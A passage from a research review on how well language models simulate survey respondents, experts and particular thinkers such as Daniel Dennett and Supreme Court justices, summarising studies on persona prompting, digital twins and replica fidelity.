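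Models can also stereotype in the other direction, by assigning a group to a person with a given trait. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had models invent a person to match a set of answers to a personality questionnaire. They then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for "psychoticism", a scale that roughly covers tough-mindedness and disregard for convention. The share of non-binary people among those GPT-4o invented rose from 29% to 89%. GPT-3.5's share stayed below 1%, so the effect varies by model.

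Relying on a few cues also affects how a simulated person's opinions fit together. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point in space. For each real person, they measure the distance to the nearest simulated person and to the nearest other real person. They divide the 95th percentile of the first set of distances by the 95th percentile of the second. A second sample of real people would score about 1, and higher scores mean the simulation leaves some kinds of people out.

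Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey. A program that drew each answer separately from the real distribution for that question scored 1.16, so the models' simulated people were less like real ones than people with randomly combined opinions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the program had the real distributions and the models did not. Once Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' answers to match those distributions, their scores fell to between 1.13 and 1.15. The models apparently capture something about which opinions go together, but less than a simple statistical model of the correlations between pairs of questions, which scored 1.04.

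### Agents built from interviews

The simulations discussed so far start from a few facts about a person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, first appeared in 2024) tested whether much richer information helps. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5.

An AI voice interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, following a script that covered topics from their life stories to their views on social issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript in the prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They dropped 27 survey questions that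 overlapped with the interview, and they never gave the model the answer it had to predict.

Participants matched their own earlier survey answers 79.5% of the time. The first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, became known for reaching 85% of people's own consistency, a figure that *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites. Such normalized scores sound less impressive next to that of a very crude guess:

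| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by 79.5% | Progress from crude guess to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

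The last column is more informative. Demographics added almost nothing to the crude guess, while the interview closed half the gap between that guess and people's own consistency, and the interview and survey together closed two thirds. But the retest figure isn't a strict ceiling on a simulation's accuracy. If someone answers "yes" 80% of the time at random, two of their answers match only 68% of the time, but a simulation that always answers "yes" matches their answers 80% of the time.

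The richer simulations also captured more of the individual. The demographic simulation agreed with the actual person 61% of the time and with a simulation that had no information about the person 75% of the time. The simulation given the interview and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time.

Some of the group-level errors shrank too. One is over-correlation, where simulated people's views on different questions correlate more strongly than real people's do. The average strength of the correlation between pairs of questions was 0.12 among participants, 0.36 in the demographic simulation and 0.21 in the richest one. The spread of answers rose from 70% to 87% of the real spread. Simulated experimental effects fell from a median of 8.2 times the real ones to 4.9 times, which is still far too large, but this is based on only five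 experiments.

The extra information did not help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation given the most information missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for the demographic simulation and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. The simulated players stayed closer than real people to the choice that earns the most money. An interview records what people believe about themselves, which may be a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake.

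Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

### Digital twins on new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built each twin by giving GPT-4.1 one person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They then invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. Of those invited, 1,784 took part in at least one study.

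They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. They also computed the correlation across people, which measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that give higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
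|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (same prompt for everyone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

All those answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, which is not a significant difference, but they did improve the correlation. To illustrate how this can happen, Peng and colleagues describe two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic simulation might give both of them a 3, while their twins might give 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the twins' ratings show which person feels less in control. That is useful for ranking people but much less useful for finding out what either of them would say.

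Even for ranking, though, the correlation is weak. The twins' answers varied less than the real participants' answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers the model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they were simulating. Like some of the models that Aher and colleagues tested, the twins tended to answer perfectly on questions with right answers, where the real participants made mistakes.

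One comparison suggests that familiarity with published research helps the twins a lot. They showed a strong effect in a classic experiment on default options, where people tend to stay with whatever option is preselected, but no effect in a new experiment designed to test the same tendency. The likely reason is contamination, meaning that the model's training data included material about the classic experiment.

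### When more information helps

Park's agents and Peng's twins both had hours of material from each person, so the amount of information can't explain the difference between them. The choice of model probably isn't the main reason either. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version raised the correlation above 0.232.

A better explanation is how closely the information relates to the questions. Park's interviews covered work, family, religion and politics, and so does the General Social Survey. According to Park and colleagues, even after they removed overlapping questions, the interviews directly contained the answer to about one scored question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. For example, if a participant says she is a full-time student, the model can infer that she has no supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues asked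 about things like privacy settings and hiring algorithms, and a personality test gives little information about those. The interviews also didn't make Park's agents more accurate in the economic games, which fits this explanation. But the two studies score accuracy differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in between, using a Taiwanese election survey. Models were given 28 of each respondent's answers, some demographic facts and the overall distribution of answers to each question. They had to predict the same person's answers to 14 other questions, most of them related to at least one of the first 28. For instance, a model was given a respondent's trust in some institutions and had to predict their trust in others.

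The best of three open models got 52.1% right. Always choosing the most common answer got 46.6%, and a random forest (a standard statistical method) trained on about 960 other respondents got 58.3%. So the model's gain over the most common answer was roughly half the random forest's, using the same answers. In Park's study, by contrast, the richest simulation did about as well as a comparable trained method, with 72.8% against 72.6%, but it used interviews and a more capable model.

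Success varied a lot by topic. The models averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare, where party loyalty nearly determines the answer, and 23% on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification. The random forest got 56% on that last question, so the answers contained useful information. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge on a sensitive subject. But two of the three models spread their answers more widely than real respondents did, which is hard to reconcile with hedging toward the middle. The models may not have known how Taiwanese people use that scale.

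Much shorter descriptions of a person work nearly as well, as we would expect if relevance matters more than volume. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries gave 68.7%, so most of the benefit came from the content rather than the person's way of speaking. Peng and colleagues likewise found that a summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers performed about the same. A page of an economist's remarks on trade would probably help a model simulate their view of a tariff more than a full biography would.

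## Telling a model that it is an expert

Most people who want a simulated expert write a prompt such as "you are a world-class physicist" and hope for better answers, without supplying even a page of an expert's remarks. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested prompts of this kind in their developer guides. Such a label doesn't teach the model any physics, so it can only help if the model has knowledge or skill that it wouldn't otherwise use.

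### Accuracy on hard questions

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Wharton School, tested six models from OpenAI and Google. It used 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, on which people with doctorates in the field score about 65%, and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times under every prompt, so chance variation is unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

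On GPQA Diamond, no expert label reliably improved any model. Matching the expert to the question didn't help either. On physics questions, for instance, a physicist label gave no significant gain, and neither did a mathematician or an economist label. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert label, and there were nine significant losses.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception. All five expert labels raised its MMLU-Pro accuracy, the engineering label by 8.9 percentage points (confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). The gain may well be real for that model, but it didn't appear in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model's only significant gain was 9.8 points on GPQA Diamond, and it came from a prompt to be a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", so expertise can't explain it.

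Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused to answer an average of 10.56 times out of 25 when told it was an expert in an unrelated field, usually citing a lack of expertise. These refusals reduce accuracy, but they arguably make the simulation more faithful, since a real economist might also decline to answer a question about organic chemistry.

One weakness of the study is that even in the baseline, a standing instruction told the models that they were "a very intelligent assistant", so the results show only what an expert label adds to that. All six models are also old by now. More recent work still finds no general benefit, though it too relies partly on older models. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), no persona helped consistently across models, though Llama 3.1 8B gained from all ten, by 8.1 to 12.8 points. The professor helped most, but most of the gain can't come from what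 the persona is supposed to know, because every persona helped by at least eight points.

### Why earlier reports were more positive

*ExpertPrompting* (2023) proposed having a model invent a distinguished expert for each instruction and then answer as that expert. According to *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), its claim of drastic improvement rested on comparisons of answer quality, which the expert version won 48.5% of the time. The replication instead measured accuracy on reasoning tests and found an average gain of about 1%, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Kong and colleagues reported in 2024 that role-play improved reasoning, but their roles included a coin, for a task about coin flips, so expertise is an unlikely explanation for at least some of the gain.

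Some of the conflict between findings comes from weak comparisons. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models. Some did not test the model without a persona, and one used a stronger model to process the persona's answers.

The studies also measured different things. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, used two kinds of test on six open models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores open answers out of 10, long expert personas raised the score for science and engineering questions by 0.60, apparently because they encouraged the format and tone that the judge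 preferred. Long personas lowered the coding score by 0.65. In one example, a model correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but when told it was a math expert, it miscounted the outcomes.

By contrast, every persona improved the reasoning, coding and science scores of models trained on long chains of reasoning, and an expert in the right field did no better than a random persona. Hu, Rostami and Thomason suggest that any long, structured prompt leads such models to reason more. Kong's coin persona may have helped in a similar way.

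### What a persona ought to change

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also asked what effect a persona should have, and turned the answer into three requirements:

- **Expertise advantage:** an expert in the task's field should score at least as well as the same model without a persona.
- **Robustness:** irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, should leave the score unchanged. The measure is the gap between the no-persona score and the worst score under any of 12 names or 6 colors.
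- **Fidelity to the stated level:** scores should rise with the persona's education, specialization and closeness to the field. The measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores follow the expected order exactly and −1 if they reverse it.

The study tested nine open models on 27 tasks. The models met the first requirement on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, mostly because the label made no significant difference. The best results came from tailoring the label to each question, such as "expert in abstract algebra" instead of "expert in math". With these narrower labels, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none.

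The models did badly on robustness. Names and colors had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Some of that drop may be chance, since it comes from the worst of 12 names, but every task had at least 200 questions, so chance is very unlikely to explain all of it. Giving a simulated physicist a name and some hobbies to make her more lifelike may therefore make her worse at physics. Spelling out the requirements in the prompt made the two largest models more robust but generally hurt the smaller ones.

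Accuracy usually rose with the stated level of education, but by an average of only 0.7 points per level. The five steps from "uneducated" to a graduate education would therefore add about 3.5 points. Among real people, the difference on these tests would be far larger.

### More depth, less clarity

Multiple-choice tests don't measure much of what people want from an expert. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. They compared three prompts: one with no role, one with a simple expert label, and one with a longer role description that another model selected to fit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

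| Quality | No role | Expert label | Selected role description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Average of six qualities | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost identical because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly cancel out. Answers scored slightly higher with the selected role than with no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38), such as whether to worry about chest pain. They scored lower with the role on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44), such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. The role descriptions also made answers longer, and judge models may score length and jargon as depth.

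Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found that answers were deeper with a role, even after controlling for length. They took tasks for which real users had assigned a role and compared eight models' answers with and without it. In the most striking example, the user wanted a method of detecting and preventing sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. With the words "as a data scientist" added, it also warned that the aggressive fluid treatment standard for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The warning is a real difference in content, but it is clinical knowledge that one would not expect from a data scientist.

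Expert depth rose by almost 20 points out of 100 in the Qwen models and by 7.7 in GPT-5.4, but did not rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6. When other judge models rescored some of the answers, their scores also showed the overall gain in depth but differed on whether the role made answers more correct.

The expert role also made all eight models less reliable at following explicit instructions, such as to write exactly eight sentences. The share of answers that met every such constraint fell by 17 to 30 points. Answers were also longer and more detailed, which left more room for unsupported specifics. Ji and colleagues examined 321 such failures in one model and found that the most common were unsupported statistics, followed by named people or institutions, both of which make an answer sound as if an expert wrote it.

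### Playing someone who knows less

A faithful simulation also has to leave out what the person doesn't know, even when that person is an expert. Economists disagree partly because they know different things, and a reviewer from another field is useful partly because they notice where an outsider gets lost.

Telling a model that it is ignorant sometimes lowers its score. In the Wharton study, o4-mini did worse on GPQA Diamond when told it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese", while GPT-4o did significantly worse only as the toddler. A real toddler would guess at every question. Less extreme roles often have no noticeable effect. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-4o correctly answered 96.0% of questions from the US medical licensing exam when playing a weak student and 95.5% when playing a strong one.

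In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) gave three models 15 student roles that differed in parents' income and education, school and test preparation. In each role, the models answered 28 SAT mathematics questions under three levels of stress. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question correctly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 95.0% as poorer students and 91.1% as richer ones, whereas real students from richer families tend to score higher. The same reversal appeared in a larger test with 45 roles. Suresh suspects that training against stereotypes caused it.

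All three models did vary their answers by role when the questions were about preferences, such as willingness to take risks or how to spend a windfall. So the roles affected their answers but didn't limit their mathematics. The test is a little unfair, because plenty of poor students are excellent at mathematics and the prompts never said that these students weren't. The questions also date from 2007, so the models may have seen them in training.

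In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) used roles with clearer limits, from kindergartener to university teacher, and 1,568 exam questions, from elementary school to British A-level. With a simple role prompt, three small open models still correctly answered 81% to 90% of the questions above their role's level. Telling them to answer "idk" to anything beyond the role cut this to 37% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen, but left OLMo at 80%. When the researchers also wrote the opening words of the model's reply to remind it of its role, OLMo's figure fell to 25%, but its accuracy on questions the role should be able to answer also fell, from 88% to 51%.

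A model that answers "idk" imitates a child poorly, because children often give wrong answers with confidence. Kang and colleagues report that base models, which have had no post-training, can reproduce many typical human mistakes, though usually less often than people make them. A base model may therefore be a better starting point for simulating novices than a more capable assistant.

Newer models are much better at withholding a specific fact. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) put information in the prompt that the character couldn't have, such as a conversation out of earshot, and checked whether the character used it. Eleven open models used the unheard speech 72 percentage points more often than guessing would produce, even though most of them could correctly say what the character had heard. GPT-6 Sol stayed at or below 1 point, and Claude Opus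 5.5 at or below 5.4. But formatting changes raised the rate from zero to 21 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had otherwise rarely leaked. Leaving the information out of the prompt reliably prevented leaks, but it can't remove knowledge from training, which is where most of a simulated expert's excess knowledge comes from.

### Whether a model playing Darwin believes him

A model playing Charles Darwin will happily say that light travels through the "luminiferous aether", a substance that 19th-century physicists believed in and that doesn't exist. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the role also changes what the model internally represents as true. They used a truth probe, which works as follows:

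1. Run 800 true and 800 false statements through the model and record its internal activity at the end of each.
2. Fit a simple classifier that separates the two sets of recordings. It amounts to a direction in the space of possible activity, with true statements toward one end.
3. Record the activity for a new statement and measure where it falls along that direction, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

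They applied this to 15 characters, including Darwin. For each, they wrote false claims that the character would have believed, such as the one about the aether, and others on similar topics that he would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. Comparing the two separates the effect of the role from a general tendency to rate falsehoods as true.

When prompted to play a character, Llama 3.3 70B identified as that character every time, but neither prompting nor light training on 300 in-character answers changed its representation of truth much. After the training, the characters' mistaken beliefs moved only 0.05 toward "true". These beliefs did score higher than falsehoods the characters would have rejected, so the role had some selective effect.

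The researchers also had the models assert a claim in character, then challenged it by saying that many experts disagree. The lightly trained models defended the characters' false beliefs 14% of the time and their true beliefs 65% of the time. In Sturgeon and colleagues' example, Darwin takes back his claim about the aether because he is "no physicist". The real Darwin might have said the same, so backing down isn't always out of character. The gap between the two rates is better evidence that the models' own knowledge influenced their answers.

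More intensive character training had a larger effect, moving the false beliefs 0.12 toward "true", and the model defended them 62% of the time. Emergent misalignment, the broad malice that can follow from narrow harmful training, shifted a different set of false claims by 0.28.

The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement seems in context rather than whether the model believes it. A statement's score also correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the model would defend it. Still, the two tests gave consistent results. In practice, if a user asks a model to play an expert whose view the model rejects, the simulated expert may concede at the first objection, even a weak one.

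### Roles that fade

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, from HAL 9000 to Michael Scott, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost the characters' knowledge and style, and their answers to a personality test moved toward those they gave without a persona. This happened faster when users asked for help with tasks than when they asked the characters about themselves.

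A persona can also become harder to recognize without a long conversation. Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, gave an AI agent one-line personas of four real experts and had other models guess which expert was answering. Adding about 7,000 characters of task material (only a few pages) to the prompt made the guesses 20 points less accurate.

When a model drifts out of an expert role, the change is probably harder to see than when it drifts out of playing HAL 9000, because the default assistant already resembles a consultant. That could make the problem worse in practice, since a user may not notice that the skeptical statistician has turned back into the ordinary assistant. Starting a new conversation for each draft seems a sensible precaution, though neither study tested it.

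### Getting expert reasoning

Someone who wants expert reasoning should probably spend less effort telling the model who it is and more telling it what to do. The useful part of the sepsis answer was the warning that a standard treatment could harm these patients. A user could ask for that directly by telling the model to identify where standard practice fails for this group and explain why. Basil and colleagues similarly recommend working on task-specific instructions and examples. Comparing the result with an answer that uses no persona takes little effort, and researchers have made the same comparison with simulated forecasters.

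A model asked to play a specific real expert may also attribute positions to that expert that the record doesn't support. Kassis asked the agent 20 questions about obscure positions that the four experts had taken. With a one-line persona, the agent made this error in one to three answers, depending on the grader. Without a persona it never did, because it declined to answer when it didn't know. The numbers are small, but all four graders saw the same pattern. When given a file compiled from the experts' published work, the agent avoided these errors and answered all 20 questions, though the questions came from the same material as the file.

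It is still unclear whether such a file also improves the agent's judgment. Kassis, who built the tool that compiles the files, tested this by planting problems in engineering tasks, but the agent caught 94% to 97% of them under every condition, including with no persona. A harder test would use decisions where the expert is known to disagree with the model's usual advice.

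## Replicas of particular thinkers: Daniel Dennett and judges

Researchers can check a replica more directly than an expert label, by asking the model and the person it imitates the same question. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness, free will and artificial intelligence for half a century, agreed to take part in the best-known check of this kind.

### The Dennett experiment

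For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Dennett, which make up most of his philosophical work. They asked Dennett ten questions on topics such as God, free will and whether dogs feel pain, and he answered each in a short paragraph. They then gave the model each question as an interview transcript that stopped where Dennett's reply should begin.

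The researchers used the first four acceptable continuations for each question. Eric Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Results*, explains that the selection rules were purely mechanical. The researchers cut each text at the first full stop after it reached roughly the length of Dennett's own answer, and threw out any that were too short or contained the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett". That removed about a third of the texts, but nobody picked answers for their quality. They also standardized the dashes and quotation marks so that punctuation wouldn't reveal which answer was Dennett's.

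Participants saw Dennett's answer mixed in with the four machine answers and guessed which was his.

| Group | People | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 5.1 of 10 (51%) |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog | 302 | 4.8 of 10 (48%) |
| Online research participants | 98 | 1.2 of 5 (24%) |
| Random guessing | – | 20% |

The researchers had predicted that the experts would get 80% right. None got all ten right, and only one got nine. The online participants, who all had college degrees, knew only that one answer came from "a well known philosopher". Most of the blog readers knew the field, since 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett.

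The experts' 51% success rate understates how well they could tell Dennett's answers from the machine's, because each of his answers appeared alongside four machine answers. On average, they chose each machine answer about 12% of the time, so they were about four times as likely to choose Dennett's. If that ratio held in a choice between two answers, they would have picked the real one about 80% of the time. They also rated Dennett's answers 3.5 out of 5 for resemblance to what he might say, against 2.3 for the machine's. So a typical answer from this replica wasn't very convincing, but the best of four often was. GPT-3 is now very old, and a current model would probably fool more of the experts.

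### What the guesses measure

The test measures whether readers can tell the replica's answers from Dennett's, not whether Dennett would make or accept the replica's arguments. Experts may recognize an answer as the model's because its prose is flat, even if Dennett would gladly endorse it, and they may mistake an answer he would reject for his own because it imitates his style.

Comments under Schwitzgebel's post suggest that many readers based their guesses on style. Dennett's answer about free will ended with a joke that we would have to institutionalize anyone who lost the ability to weigh reasons. One reader, who had never heard of Dennett, found that answer easy to spot after learning from the previous question that he makes jokes. Another thought the same joke was a typical GPT-3 swerve into an unrelated topic. A third noticed that Dennett uses first names for people he knows. Blog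 readers and experts scored nearly the same, which also suggests that deep knowledge of Dennett's views helped little, though most of the blog readers knew his work too.

Dennett's own judgment is better evidence about the content. He told Vice, for *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, that most of the machine answers were pretty good, a few were nonsense or got nothing about his views right, and he would sign on to a few of the best. Whether he would endorse the answers is roughly what matters for fidelity, but he made only a general remark. If he had rated each of the 40 answers, his ratings would have been more useful than the guesses.

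The experiment also lacked a baseline without a persona. All the machine-written answers came from the fine-tuned model, so it's unclear how much the 284 books and articles added to what GPT-3 could already write about Dennett. No one asked a Dennett scholar to imitate him either, which would have shown how well a knowledgeable human does at the same task.

### Could a robot have beliefs?

The experts did worst on a question about whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether a chess computer differs in this respect from a human being. Eleven of the 25 chose a machine answer according to which some existing robots already have beliefs, with the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks's work as the example. Eight chose another machine answer, in which the chess computer's internal representations were a kind of fiction. Only five chose Dennett's, which was that today's smart machines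 don't have beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. (The answer about fictions had an unfair advantage. Schwitzgebel later found that he had miscounted the length of Dennett's reply and let that answer run too long.)

The experts had good reasons for their choice. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett was known for the view that to have beliefs and desires is just to be something whose behavior people can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally. By that standard, a chess program has beliefs, because the easiest way to predict its next move is to suppose that it believes its queen is under threat and wants to save it. Late in his career Dennett became much more skeptical about AI and warned of "counterfeit people", but this was a small part of his writing. Schwitzgebel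 (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, therefore suggests that the replica, nicknamed DigiDan, was arguably truer to Dennett's body of work than Dennett was.

Dennett may have changed his mind less than this suggests. According to Schwitzgebel's 2022 post, he later wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he still thought chess computers were agents of a very limited kind, whose moves people can predict by attributing beliefs to them. So some of the difference between his answer and his published work probably comes from fitting a complicated position into two sentences. Either way, his answer that day was hard to predict from his published work.

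One of the machine answers about free will shows the same problem more plainly. In it, "Dennett" was working on a book called *Freedom Evolves*, due out the following year. The book came out in 2003, almost twenty years before the experiment. The real Dennett could not have made that mistake, but decades of undated training text give a model no basis for favoring the Dennett of 2022 over the Dennett of 2002, and a prompt that contains only his name doesn't specify which one the user wants.

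Schwitzgebel calls a replica a snapshot, or an average, of what a person has produced over time. A reader of his 2025 post proposed giving recent writings more weight, or training the model with each text's date. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible, but warned that relying too heavily on a few late writings could make the answers strange or unstable. Dates help only with changes of mind that the person has published. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman pointed out that Dennett presumably changed his view by thinking further, and that an AI would have to question itself to do the same.

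### Fidelity and novelty

Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who built a replica of him called e-Schwitz, argues that replicas face a trade-off between fidelity and novelty. At one extreme, the replica only quotes its subject. Dennett discussed using DigiDan to find quotations, but most users want an answer to a question that the person never addressed. At the other extreme, the answers are random or generic. Sharma compares this to an app that recommends restaurants. Suggesting only the places where someone already eats is useless, and so is suggesting places at random. The app should find new restaurants that resemble the old ones, and the user might want to adjust how similar they are.

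The comparison is helpful, but "fidelity" here means closeness to the existing writings, which is narrower than matching what the person would say. An answer to a new question can be novel and still be exactly what Dennett would have said, but nobody can check it against his books. As a replica moves away from its sources, users lose the ability to tell a good extrapolation from a bad one, unless they can ask the person.

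Researchers who move to a new topic provide a way to test this, because their next papers show what they actually did. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, collected the first-author papers of 217 AI researchers and ran their main tests on 100 of them. They gave models a researcher's earlier papers and had them reason as that researcher about a problem from the researcher's newest topic. A smaller model then compared the result with the reasoning in the real paper, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.1 scored as follows:

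| Papers given to the model | Match with the real reasoning |
|---|---|
| None | 3.64 |
| Another researcher's | 3.49 |
| The researcher's own, on earlier topics | 3.62 |
| The researcher's own, on the new topic | 3.72 |

Language models did better with a researcher's own earlier papers than with someone else's, but they did just as well with no papers, so the first result is not good evidence of a faithful replica. On five further scores for consistency with the researcher's habits of thought, models scored higher with the researcher's own papers than with none, but by an average of only 0.05.

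Three senior PhD students also read a sample of the outputs. When GPT-5.1 had only papers on earlier topics, they judged that it had carried over the researcher's way of thinking in 2% of cases and simply imitated the earlier research in 51%. For the open model Qwen-3-235B, the figures were 0% and 58%. The students agreed with each other only moderately, and a close colleague of the researcher might also have failed by their standard. Still, reusing somebody's old methods on a new problem is the failure that Sharma's trade-off predicts, and it would be serious for replicas of alignment researchers, whose users mostly want reactions to new proposals.

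### Predicting judges from their earlier opinions

Judges are easier to test than philosophers, because they publish their reasons for decades and every new case forces them to take a side. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, a study from October 2026, tried to predict how US Supreme Court justices would answer the main legal question in a case. The method replaces the justice's writings with a short numerical profile:

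1. A model reads each earlier opinion that the justice wrote and places it on 14 scales. One runs from following the text of a law to following its purpose, and another from judicial restraint to judicial activism. An opinion scores −1 for one side, +1 for the other and 0 if the model can't tell.
2. The researchers average the nonzero scores on each scale, which gives a profile of 14 numbers.
3. The model receives the facts of a new case, a yes-or-no legal question and the profile, but not the justice's name, and predicts the answer.

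The test used 110 cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent, and the model had to predict the author of each. Without a profile, the prompt is the same for both authors, so the model gives both the same answer and is right exactly half the time. The averages for ten models were:

| Justice to predict | No profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the majority opinion | 90.9% | 82.9% |
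| Author of the dissent | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| Both | 50.0% | 61.7% |

The profile therefore added 11.7 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 71.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna got only 51.5%.

The 90.9% probably reflects contamination, with the models recalling how the Court had ruled, as Zheng and colleagues also believe. Always giving the more common of "yes" and "no" would have matched the Court only 57% of the time. To simulate a dissenter, a profile then has to move the model away from the ruling it recalls, and the profiles usually failed to do this. They still carried some information, because the models chose the dissenting side 41% of the time when given the dissenter's profile and only 17% when given the profile of the majority opinion's author. On a case that the Court hasn't decided yet, the models would have no ruling to recall, and a profile might work better or worse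 than it did here.

The profile may also be little more than a party label, since simulated voters rely heavily on party. One of the 14 scales runs from conservatism to liberalism, and the gain was still 10.1 points when the researchers removed it. This is only partly reassuring, because several other scales also track ideology, such as the one on whether the law may treat groups differently to correct disadvantages. A model might also recognize a justice from the profile and the case together, even without the name.

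Judges change their views too, so Zheng and colleagues tried giving recent opinions more weight, with an opinion's weight halving every five years. Suppose a justice favored the text of the law in opinions from ten and five years ago, and its purpose in one written now. If text scores −1 and purpose scores +1, the plain average is −0.33, which leans toward the text. With weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1, the average becomes +0.14, which leans slightly toward purpose. Using only the latest opinion would give +1.

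| How the profile combines opinions | Gain from opinions the justice wrote | Gain when adding opinions the justice only joined |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| Weight halves every five years | 11.9 | 12.7 |
| Latest opinion only | 8.8 | 8.6 |

Weighting opinions by age barely helped, and discarding the older ones lowered the score by about three points, presumably because a single opinion reflects the case as much as the judge. This fits Schwitzgebel's warning about relying on a small set of recent texts. But the figures average over every case, and most justices probably keep most of their views, so the averages don't show whether recency helps on the few issues where a justice's view has changed. Those are the issues that would produce an error like DigiDan's.

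### Replicas judged by their subjects

Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher best known for his work on animals, has assessed his own replica. According to *Sentience and Beyond*, an interview with the replica, it began as a simple chatbot persona that its designer, Sankalpa Ghose, showed him. Ghose (2025), in *Is that what I think like?*, describes how the two developed it from Singer's writings and released it to the public. When Singer reviewed an early version, he found the answers accurate about his views but the style less direct than his own. He also disliked the word "delves", which he never uses.

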